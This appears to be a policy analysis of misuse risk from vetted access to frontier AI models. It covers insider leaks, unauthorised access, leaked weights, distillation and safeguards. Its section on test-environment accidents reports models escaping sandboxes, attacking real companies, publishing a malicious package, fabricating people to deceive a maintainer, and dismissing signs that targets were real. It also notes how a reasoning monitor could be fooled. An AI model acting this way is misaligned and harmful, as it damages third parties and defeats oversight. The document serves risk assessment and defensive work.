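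In May, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) named a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, as the culprit and announced its removal from the programme, along with tighter controls. The notice blamed the company and mentioned no individual, so outsiders can't tell whether an employee acted alone or followed company policy. The damage was limited because customers who had installed the fix were already safe.

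The SharePoint attacks did far more damage, but the evidence of a leak is weaker. In July 2025 hackers broke into organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that the security firm Eye Security had confirmed four waves of attacks and more than 400 compromised systems, some in government agencies. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported that Microsoft was investigating whether its early-warning system had leaked.

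Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative said that partners had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and that someone in the programme had most likely used them to build the exploits, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. This is an informed guess, and the attackers could also have found the flaws themselves or worked them out from Microsoft's first fix, which was incomplete.

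Microsoft changed the rules without publicly blaming any partner. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that the company had limited access for members in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. The change affects about a dozen Chinese companies. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) explained that these companies no longer get exploit code. Instead, they get a general written description, and only when the patch comes out, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*.

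These restrictions are aimed at institutions more than at rogue employees. An engineer who gives a ministry details of a flaw because the law requires it isn't breaking the employer's rules, and a background check would find nothing wrong. For a similar reason, Anthropic turns away applicants who could be legally forced to hand over their access.

A leak from Glasswing could be worse than a leak from MAPP. A MAPP warning covers one flaw and loses most of its value once customers install the patch, while a Glasswing member can keep looking for new flaws for as long as its access lasts. A Glasswing leak may also be harder to trace. Microsoft could recognize its own markers in the 2012 code, but a flaw that a bank's engineer finds with Mythos has no markers unless someone adds them. If the engineer sells the flaw to a buyer who uses it quietly, there may be no public evidence of the leak.

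### The Trenchant executive

Peter Williams, Trenchant's general manager, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. According to US prosecutors, Williams copied exploit components from the company's secure networks and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers included the Russian government. The broker promised millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Trenchant lost about $35 million, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to just over seven years in prison.

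Vetting probably would not have kept Williams out. Trenchant's work is secret, so its staff go through much stricter checks than an identity check with a passport and a selfie, and Williams had earlier worked for Australia's signals-intelligence agency. When the company learned that one of its products had leaked, it put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry.

The case is probably the closest parallel to a rogue user of Mythos, because the stolen goods were exploits. Exploits have an established market, and in the Windows tests a restricted model produced them for about $2,000 each. Those were exploits for patched flaws, which are worth much less than exploits for unknown ones, but Mythos Preview finds unknown flaws too.

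Williams had to take finished products from a secure network, which few people at Trenchant could have done. A penetration tester with Red Team Access could ask the model for an exploit for an authorized test, use it in the test and then sell a copy. The sale would happen away from Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic's logs would contain only legitimate queries from a tester doing approved work.

### The anthrax letters

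In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick and concluded that Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist in charge of the flask, had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. By then the FBI had spent years pursuing another scientist, whom it later cleared.

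The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work and reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source, but weaker than the FBI had suggested. It concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from. This leaves open the possibility that the sender was someone else with access to the flask, or an outsider. It doesn't clear Ivins, because the council did not review the rest of the FBI's case, such as his unexplained late nights in the laboratory.

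If the FBI was right, a single person among more than a hundred carried out the deadliest biological attack in American history. Investigators may also turn to the most trusted insiders for help. Ivins helped the FBI examine the letters early in its investigation, and Williams led Trenchant's inquiry.

The parallel with AI models is looser here than for exploits. Ivins, if guilty, carried out the attacks without AI, using spores he already had and decades of practice in handling them. A life scientist with access to Mythos 5.2 gets information, and would still need a pathogen, a laboratory and time alone in it. But scientists at high-security laboratories have all of these, and a biology programme with fewer safeguards would be most useful to them.

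### How often insiders misuse access

Nobody can calculate a misuse rate from the Trenchant and anthrax cases, because they are famous for what went wrong and a rate would also have to count the laboratories and exploit developers where nothing went wrong. Microsoft's programme is more useful for estimating a rate because its approximate size and age are known.

About 100 firms over 17 years amount to 1,700 firm-years, or somewhat fewer if the programme started small. One confirmed leak in that time is a rate of 1 in 1,700 per firm per year. If the SharePoint attacks also began with a partner, the rate is 1 in 850. At these rates, Glasswing's 200 or so members would leak 0.12 to 0.24 times a year, or once every four to eight years.

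The worked example assumed 0.5 attempts a year among 5,000 users. That is two to four times as many as you would expect from Microsoft's record, which looks reasonable because Microsoft's count includes only leaks that came to light. But Microsoft's rate is very uncertain, since a single leak in 1,700 firm-years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 67,000. The possible misuse also differs, because Microsoft's partners could only leak information, while a vetted user of a model can also attack someone directly.

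The figure applies to organizations and can't be converted into a rate per person without knowing how many people at each firm saw the warnings. This makes it hard to apply to Anthropic's Defense Access tier, which has no default limit on users. A company that gives the model to 2,000 employees is much more likely to give it to a rogue employee than a firm that limits it to a security team of ten, though most of the 2,000 would not know what to do with an exploit.

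### Harmful use as policy

Trenchant's ordinary business was supplying exploits to the US government and its allies. The exploits Williams stole could do the same things for Russian users as for American ones. The theft and the buyer made his conduct a crime, so whether offensive use of a model counts as misuse depends heavily on who is using it and who is judging.

Under OpenAI's terms, Trusted Access is for authorized defensive work on systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. The law is a separate standard and varies between countries. The table applies both standards to some things an institution might do.

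| Use | Within OpenAI's terms for vetted users? | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| A bank attacks a competitor's systems | No | No |
| An intelligence agency breaks into a foreign ministry | No | Often at home, not in the target's country |
| An agency searches phone calls that it collected in bulk | No, though a separate contract might allow it | Often at home |
| A security firm uses its access to win customers from rivals | Yes, if the work is defensive and authorized | Usually |

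Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, thinks the debate about AI rules pays too little attention to risky uses of advanced models out of public view. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argued in October that safeguards must address these uses as well as public releases. The White House's framework leaves this gap because it mainly covers testing models before a broad release, and an agency could use a restricted model for years without one.

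The US government has already fought one developer over such limits. Anthropic's contract with the Department of Defense ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop these restrictions in February 2026, the department designated it a "supply chain risk". A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

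Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reported that the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

Restricting an organization to lawful use does not rule out intrusive surveillance, because some of it is legal. An executive order on foreign intelligence sometimes allows US agencies to collect communications without a specific target. In one programme, the National Security Agency recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, according to Just Security. No agency has enough staff to listen to a whole country's calls, but a language model could transcribe and search them, which would make bulk collection much more intrusive without any change in the law.

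Companies might be tempted to misuse their access in subtler ways. Glasswing's members look for flaws in open-source code that their competitors also use, and a member that found one could fix its own products first and delay telling everyone else. This would be hard to detect and would leave other companies exposed for longer than necessary. There is no public evidence that any member has done this, and most would probably consider it bad practice.

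People usually reply that lawful offensive use isn't misuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies the word only to malicious actors, and few Americans would call their own intelligence services malicious. A democratic government that breaks into a terrorist group's servers may prevent more harm than it causes. People in the targeted country may disagree, and so may a foreign member of Glasswing.

The estimate depends heavily on whether a government agency's own hacking counts as misuse. Suppose one agency uses a restricted model in one hacking operation a week, or 26 in six months, and the model raises each operation's chance of success by 4 percentage points, the invented figure used earlier for a state with its own experts. That adds about one successful intrusion, compared with 0.045 from all the rogue employees and leaks in the worked example. If the agency's operations count as misuse, they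 make up nearly all of the added risk. It is probably best to report the two figures separately, because a combined total would hide the political judgement that these operations are misuse.

Another reply is that these institutions already have strong tools, so a restricted model adds little. That argument is fairly convincing for surveillance. Transcribing and searching phone calls doesn't require a frontier model, and an agency can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no developer can enforce terms of use. Refusing it a restricted model would barely slow its surveillance. The argument is weaker for hacking well-defended targets, and it hardly applies to smaller states and police forces that have no experts of their own.

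The Pentagon already has eight companies' models on its classified networks. Adding a ninth company's models might make almost no difference, even though the eight together could make a large one.

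## How could access pass to people who were never vetted?

People who were never vetted could, without permission, use someone else's login to a model on the developer's servers, get a copy of the weights, or train their own model on the restricted model's answers. The developer can close a login once it learns of the problem, but it can't take back copied weights or the abilities of a model trained on saved answers.

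### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and people it had not approved were using the model the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, that a handful of people in a private online forum had used the model regularly since the launch. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* described the forum as a Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

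SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used this person's credentials. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group guessed the model's location with the help of information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

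Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

The group said its members were curious and meant no harm. Bloomberg's source said they had not used the model for cybersecurity. But they reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection, so their restraint may have come partly from fear of Anthropic's monitoring. If so, the monitoring limited what they did with the model but did not reveal their access, which they still had when the story came out.

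The same source claimed the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. That would point to a much wider failure, but the claim comes from one unnamed person.

The trade site VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off their access, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities. There seems to be no later public account of what the investigation found.

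If the reports are right, little of lasting value leaked. Anthropic could end the access by closing an account, and in June it shut off two models for all customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A criminal group with the same two weeks of access could have done lasting damage, because it would have kept any exploits the model wrote, and those would have worked until the software's owners fixed the flaws.

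The reported leak came from a contractor that tests models, not from a member of Project Glasswing, so stricter checks on members such as Apple or JPMorganChase would not have stopped it. The risk of such a leak is part of the baseline when Anthropic decides whether to admit another bank, because the contractor has access either way, but all of it is added risk when the decision is whether to let an outside firm test a model.

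### Did hostile states have access too?

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the companies in Glasswing, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had.

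The first claim is reasonable, even though this leak started elsewhere. The second is a guess. The forum got access because one member already had credentials, and a state would have needed its own contractor or a stolen login. The sale of Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker suggests that a state could easily get either. A state would also have kept its access quiet, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no state got in.

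Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos was in effect a challenge to hackers, and that merely claiming to have gained access would count as a success. This is a reason to be sceptical of claims that come without a demonstration.

A more specific allegation, about the newer Mythos 5, followed in June. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House had imposed its export limits "partly over suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed" the model, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). Nobody has publicly confirmed this. According to a short summary, AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, spoke publicly about a warning that users could bypass the safeguards, and Anthropic said China had not come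 up in its talks with the government.

Only three days passed between the launch of Mythos 5 and the government's order, which makes the allegation harder to believe. It is still possible, because intruders could have got in before the launch, and the Discord group needed less than a day to gain access.

Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that by 1 July the government was lifting the controls on both models. If officials had confirmed a Chinese breach, they might have kept the controls longer, though Anthropic could also have closed the gap by then. A hostile state could plausibly have used one of the Mythos models, but the public evidence doesn't show that this is likely.

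### Leaked weights

Meta shared LLaMA's weights with approved researchers in early 2023, and they ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors made worse by inadequate protections. That describes Meta's part in the leak, but whoever uploaded the files presumably did so on purpose.

The leak of a model made by the French developer Mistral is a closer parallel to today's vetted programmes, because it came from a company that Mistral had selected. The model, called Miqu, appeared on the message board 4chan in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

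Someone had quantised the leaked copy, reducing the precision of its numbers to make the model smaller. The copy also carried a watermark, which can help a developer trace a copy to the customer who received it but doesn't let the developer retrieve it.

The leak gave the public a somewhat better model than the ones they could already download. In users' first tests, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, on most tasks, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch played down the loss. Miqu was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, a Meta model whose weights were already public.

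| Case | Who had approved access | What outsiders got | Could the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Researchers | The full weights | No |
| Mistral's Miqu, 2024 | An early-access customer | A compressed copy of the weights | No |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A contractor that evaluates models | Use of the hosted model | Yes, except for saved answers |

The Discord group was small and had to worry about who was watching. Nobody who downloaded LLaMA or Miqu had to.

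A leak of weights is permanent, but the risk it adds shrinks as other models catch up. If someone had published the weights of Mythos 5 in June 2026, attackers would have had a model that no open-weight model matched on AISI's simulated networks until Kimi K3.1 Pro became open-weight in November. They could have done a great deal of harm in those five months, with no one monitoring their use. After that, the leaked copy would have added little to attacks on networks like those, though it might still have been better at writing exploits.

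Glasswing's members only send queries, so they can't leak weights as Mistral's customer did. The programme may still make the weights slightly easier to steal. Members can reach the model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic presumably runs copies of it in more places than it would if only its own staff used it. Most of that added risk comes from starting the programme, and admitting one more bank adds almost nothing.

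### How distillation copies abilities

A company can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the developer's servers. For example, to make its own model better at programming, it can send a stronger model many programming problems, save the answers and train its own model to give similar ones. If this works, the weaker model also improves on problems that were not in the set.

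Developers look for unusual query volume because they can't identify a distiller from a single query. A distiller can ask the same question as an ordinary customer and get the same answer, and it breaks the developer's terms only by how it uses that answer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes distillers as querying a model millions of times.

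In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Lawfare. That averages only about 670 exchanges per account. Google reported a smaller attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini.

A vetted organization would struggle to hide 16 million exchanges but might easily hide 100,000. A firm with Anthropic's Specialized Access can have 25 users, who would reach 100,000 in six months if each sent about 22 queries a day. A security firm that has the model scan code around the clock could send far more for legitimate reasons. Whether 100,000 answers are enough to copy anything useful depends on the ability being copied and the model the distiller starts with.

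### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. It alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, hiding behind intermediaries and shared subscriptions.

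The agencies also said that DeepSeek had used American models' answers to train R1 and V3, so its widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out the true cost of that data. They said that Moonshot had used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government, which they thought was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that being aware of a campaign is different from directing it.

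None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the claims as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The ministry also said the accusations had no legal basis and politicized a normal technical and commercial issue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

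These replies are hard to reconcile, because Chinese companies have little reason to deny distillation if it is normal and everyone does it. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry had already taken both positions over Kimi K3, flatly rejecting the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries commonly distil models.

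The American account also has inconsistent dates. The agencies say DeepSeek's work for R1 and V3 took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used, and Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3 that year, so the agencies may simply have been careless with the dates.

The claim about Kimi K3 is more surprising. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, when Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days because of the suspension in June. Moonshot could have collected many of Fable 5's answers in that time and used them in the last stage of training, but those answers can't account for most of what Kimi K3 can do.

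### What vetted access adds to distillation

Public accounts already give distillers most of what they want. All the models that the agencies list for DeepSeek and Moonshot were publicly available. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so a company that can collect answers from Fable gains almost nothing by infiltrating a bank to ask Mythos ordinary programming questions.

A distiller would gain more from a vetted organization's saved work in the areas where Fable's safeguards block or limit answers. A vetted security team can save complete exploits and the steps that led to them, which a distiller can't easily get from a public account. Kimi K3's test results are consistent with this. In July, it scored less than half as much as the best American models on the UK and US institutes' cyber benchmarks. If Moonshot did train it on Fable's answers, those answers had not given it Fable's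 cyber abilities. But the short time available or the limits of distillation itself could also explain the gap.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote in an April memo that distillers can't reproduce the full capabilities of the original model but can deliberately strip out its safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A partial copy of a cyber model could therefore be more useful to a criminal than the original with its safeguards on.

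Vetted access adds the most risk when no comparable model is public. From 7 April to 9 June 2026, anyone trying to distill a Mythos-class Claude model could get its answers only through someone with restricted access. The same will be true of Anthropic's next model if vetted users get it while general releases are on hold.

### How often access leaks

LLaMA, Miqu and Mythos Preview are three well-known leaks in a little over three years. Calculating a leak rate would require knowing how many organizations had restricted access to some model during that time, and nobody has published that number. The rate would be one in ten if there were 30 such organizations, but one in a thousand if there were 3,000.

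The number of leaks is also uncertain. All three known leaks became public because the people involved wanted others to know. Two groups put the weights online, and the third gave a journalist a demonstration. A spy or a criminal would do neither, so the true number is probably higher than three. Hurel and colleagues also note that companies disclose few incidents and that there is no comprehensive system for reporting them publicly. But the three known cases are famous because they went wrong, and looking only at them would make it seem that restricted access always leaks.

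The worked example assumed that 1% of organizations leak access in six months. Project Glasswing's size is public, so it can provide a rough check on that assumption. About 50 organizations had access for the first eight weeks and about 200 have had it for the six months since, equivalent to roughly 220 organizations for half a year each. At the assumed rate, Glasswing's members would have had about two leaks by now.

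No leak from a member has been publicly confirmed. If the rate were 1% and every leak became public, there would still be about an 11% chance of seeing none. Under the same assumption that every leak becomes public, seeing none rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.4%. If only one leak in five became public, that limit would rise to about 7%. The assumed 1% could therefore be several times too low, or much too high.

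The calculation also leaves out the contractor through which the Discord group got in, because that contractor was not a Glasswing member. An estimate of leaks has to count every outside firm that can reach the model, including those that test it for the developer or manage its logins. The public knows roughly how many members Glasswing has, but not how many other firms have access.

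## How much do screening, monitoring and technical limits lower the risk?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much any control reduces misuse of a restricted model. The evidence is mostly expert judgement, plus some accidents in 2026 that showed how long a failure can go unnoticed.

### Access depth and risk

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran a taskforce on outside access to frontier models. Hurel and colleagues wrote its report, published in May 2026, after consulting 39 experts, partly in three workshops. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project.

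The report covers companies and independent researchers who test closed models. It leaves out government regulators and law enforcement, and it doesn't deal with customers such as banks, so its ratings apply to them only by analogy. It borrows three access levels from Charnock and colleagues, which combine access to the model with information about it:

- AL1: black-box access and basic documentation.
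- AL2: grey-box access, including fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and more detail about the model's training and safeguards.
- AL3: white-box access, the training data and the developer's own safety findings.

The taskforce then rated how much each type of access contributes to eight risks. The table shows its ratings for three of the types, with a dash where the taskforce thought a risk did not apply.

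| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft, including distillation | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | High |
| Getting round safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Using the model for real-world harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure of secrets | Low | High | Medium |
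| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its authorization | Medium | – | High |

"High" means the attack would be much harder without this access, "medium" means the access helps but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. Model theft is rated medium for query access, because a user can distil the model from its answers, and high for read access to internals, because a user might copy the weights directly. Someone who can change the internals could also remove the safety training or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave.

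These ratings are expert judgement informed by research and known incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Some look odd, such as the risk of theft being rated only medium for people who can change the model's internals, even though the taskforce's example is someone taking the weights with the safety training already removed.

A bigger problem for vetted access is that the matrix doesn't distinguish between models with and without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only models in AL1, the shallowest level of access, so organizations at that level can get the version that is easiest to misuse.

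### What each control can reduce

Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls for seven of the eight risks, all except tampering with the model. They don't estimate how well these controls work. The table below matches the main controls to the parts of the added-risk formula.

| Control | What it reduces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screening organizations and staff | Insider attempts, careless organizations | People who become dishonest later |
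| Strong logins | Leaks through stolen passwords | Users who share their access, stolen software keys |
| Use limits | People who can reach the model | Users who ignore the rules |
| Time limits | Attempts and leaks per organization, forgotten accounts | Answers that users have saved |
| Supervised or on-site access | Copying of weights and documents | What people remember |
| Monitoring | Attempts that nobody stops, outsiders reached by each leak | Misuse that looks like normal work |
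| Revocation | Further use after discovery | Saved answers, copied weights |

Screening can cover an organization's security as well as its staff's honesty. Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing evaluators' security before giving them access, which would reduce leaks even if every employee were honest. Developers already do some of this through their eligibility rules.

Login rules often depend on trust too. IT Brief New Zealand reports that individual users of OpenAI's most cyber-focused models must turn on a special security setting, but organizations can instead attest that they already use logins that phishing sites can't capture, such as hardware keys.

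A hardware key wouldn't stop a contractor from letting friends use an account, which may be what happened with Mythos Preview. It also wouldn't protect the tokens that programs use in place of passwords. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen such tokens from a chatbot called Drift and used them to take large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts.

Limits on use can reduce the number of users. OpenAI allows Trusted Access only for approved internal work, so a security firm can't build it into a product for its clients. Time limits work best when they are automatic, because people forget to close accounts. The taskforce recommends credentials that expire automatically and a checklist for when an evaluator's work ends.

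Supervised access is most useful for people who need to see model internals or confidential documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving auditors monitored devices or having them work at the developer's offices, and splitting an audit among several people so that none of them sees everything. These measures are practical for a few auditors but hardly for 200 companies that want to scan their own code every day.

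Screening, monitoring and strong logins can together lower the risk a lot. In the worked example, the insider part falls from 0.025 to about 0.006 extra successes if screening halves the number of insiders who attempt misuse and monitoring stops three-quarters of attempts instead of half. The leak part falls from 0.02 to 0.002 if strong logins halve the number of leaks and monitoring catches leaks early enough that each reaches 10 outsiders instead of 50. The total is then about 0.008, less than a fifth of the original 0.045.

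That result assumes the controls fail independently. If one overworked security team checks the staff, manages the logins and reads the alerts, a single failure could disable all three controls.

### Monitoring and confidentiality

Monitoring works better when the developer keeps a record of what users do. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts. A filter that checks each exchange and then deletes it can miss the pattern. Anthropic therefore began keeping customers' data for 30 days when it released Fable 5.

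Many customers found this hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. Strict rules govern who may see law firms' privileged documents and drug companies' safety reports. A company that lets another firm store such data may also have to notify all its customers and change its contracts with them.

Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026, after customers had raised concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. It works as follows:

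1. The customer stores the record of its activity in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that activity for signs of serious misuse, including stolen logins and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.
3. The alerts go to the customer, whose own staff investigate them. No Anthropic employee has to read the data.

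An employer's own monitoring should work fairly well against a rogue employee or a stolen login, because the employer wants to catch both. A bank, for example, also knows which tests it has assigned to an engineer, so it can judge a suspicious request better than Anthropic can.

Alerts go to the customer organization, so the system is much weaker when the organization itself is misusing the model. It could also fail if the person who reads the alerts is the culprit. Something similar happened at Trenchant, which put the thief in charge of its leak inquiry. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify what happens if a customer ignores an alert.

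More than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, helped design Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes these customers as a self-selected group of large buyers. Smaller companies may not have anyone trained to investigate the alerts.

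Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available later in the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention, so Anthropic temporarily gave up the 30-day record of their use that it had considered necessary in June. Losing this record would matter more for vetted users of Mythos, because they have fewer real-time filters than Fable users.

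### Accidents in outside test environments

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organizations during safety tests. It had started looking after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth in September.

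All four incidents happened in tests built by one partner, the security company Irregular. The models had to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The models' cyber safeguards were off, as is normal in tests of what a model can do.

- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
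- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took login details and got into a database of real user data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the target was real.

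Nobody involved wanted to attack a real company, so these incidents were accidents and don't belong in either part of the misuse estimate. Anthropic first attributed them mainly to the faulty set-up. By September it had concluded that the models' behavior was also a cause, because they had dismissed evidence that the targets were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. A developer could make the same set-up mistake in its own test environment, so refusing outsiders access would not remove the risk.

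The incidents are still relevant to misuse because they show how slowly people noticed them. The earliest of the first three dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January but came to light only in August because the first search had missed the relevant records. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything. The models had not tried to hide their actions, but a dishonest tester would.

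The worked example assumed that the developer or the employer stops half of all insider attempts. If they stopped none, the insider part would double to 0.05 and the total would rise to 0.07. Assuming they stopped none may be more realistic for outside testing before July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records after the fact, and that outside evaluations were the main gap in its security work. This evidence is less relevant to Glasswing's members, whose use Anthropic may have watched more closely.

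The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed a similar failure much sooner. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access so that the models could download tools. In 10 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

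In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but thought that several cases had come close to causing harm.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, which had spotted data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had no system for watching the test itself, and a model that avoided Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

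Both organizations have since tightened their controls. AISI is adding real-time monitoring and will require a specific reason for allowing internet access. Anthropic now asks outside testers of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

- Run cyber tests in an isolated environment, normally without internet access, and check the isolation before each test.
- Have the model try to escape from that environment under close supervision before the real test.
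- Make sure the task is solvable, because models look for other routes when it isn't.
- Tell the model which targets and actions it may use.
- Monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing similar rules for partners that use Mythos 5 for their own defence.

Anthropic also tested its monitors against the incidents and found that its new real-time monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A separate system that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it would have classed the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. A rogue tester could try to exploit the same weakness by describing a real attack as an exercise.

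### The cost to safety testing

Limits on outside evaluators also make dangerous abilities harder for them to find. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators usually get too little access, information and time. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

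Queries alone can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities could estimate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that a model doesn't show when simply asked. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats query access as a minimum and expects stronger assurance to require deeper access.

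Developers worry about their trade secrets as well as misuse. The table compares their main concerns with the safeguards that Charnock and colleagues propose.

| Concern | Proposed safeguard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators copy the weights | Tools that work through the developer's interface | Detailed outputs can still reveal parts of the model's design |
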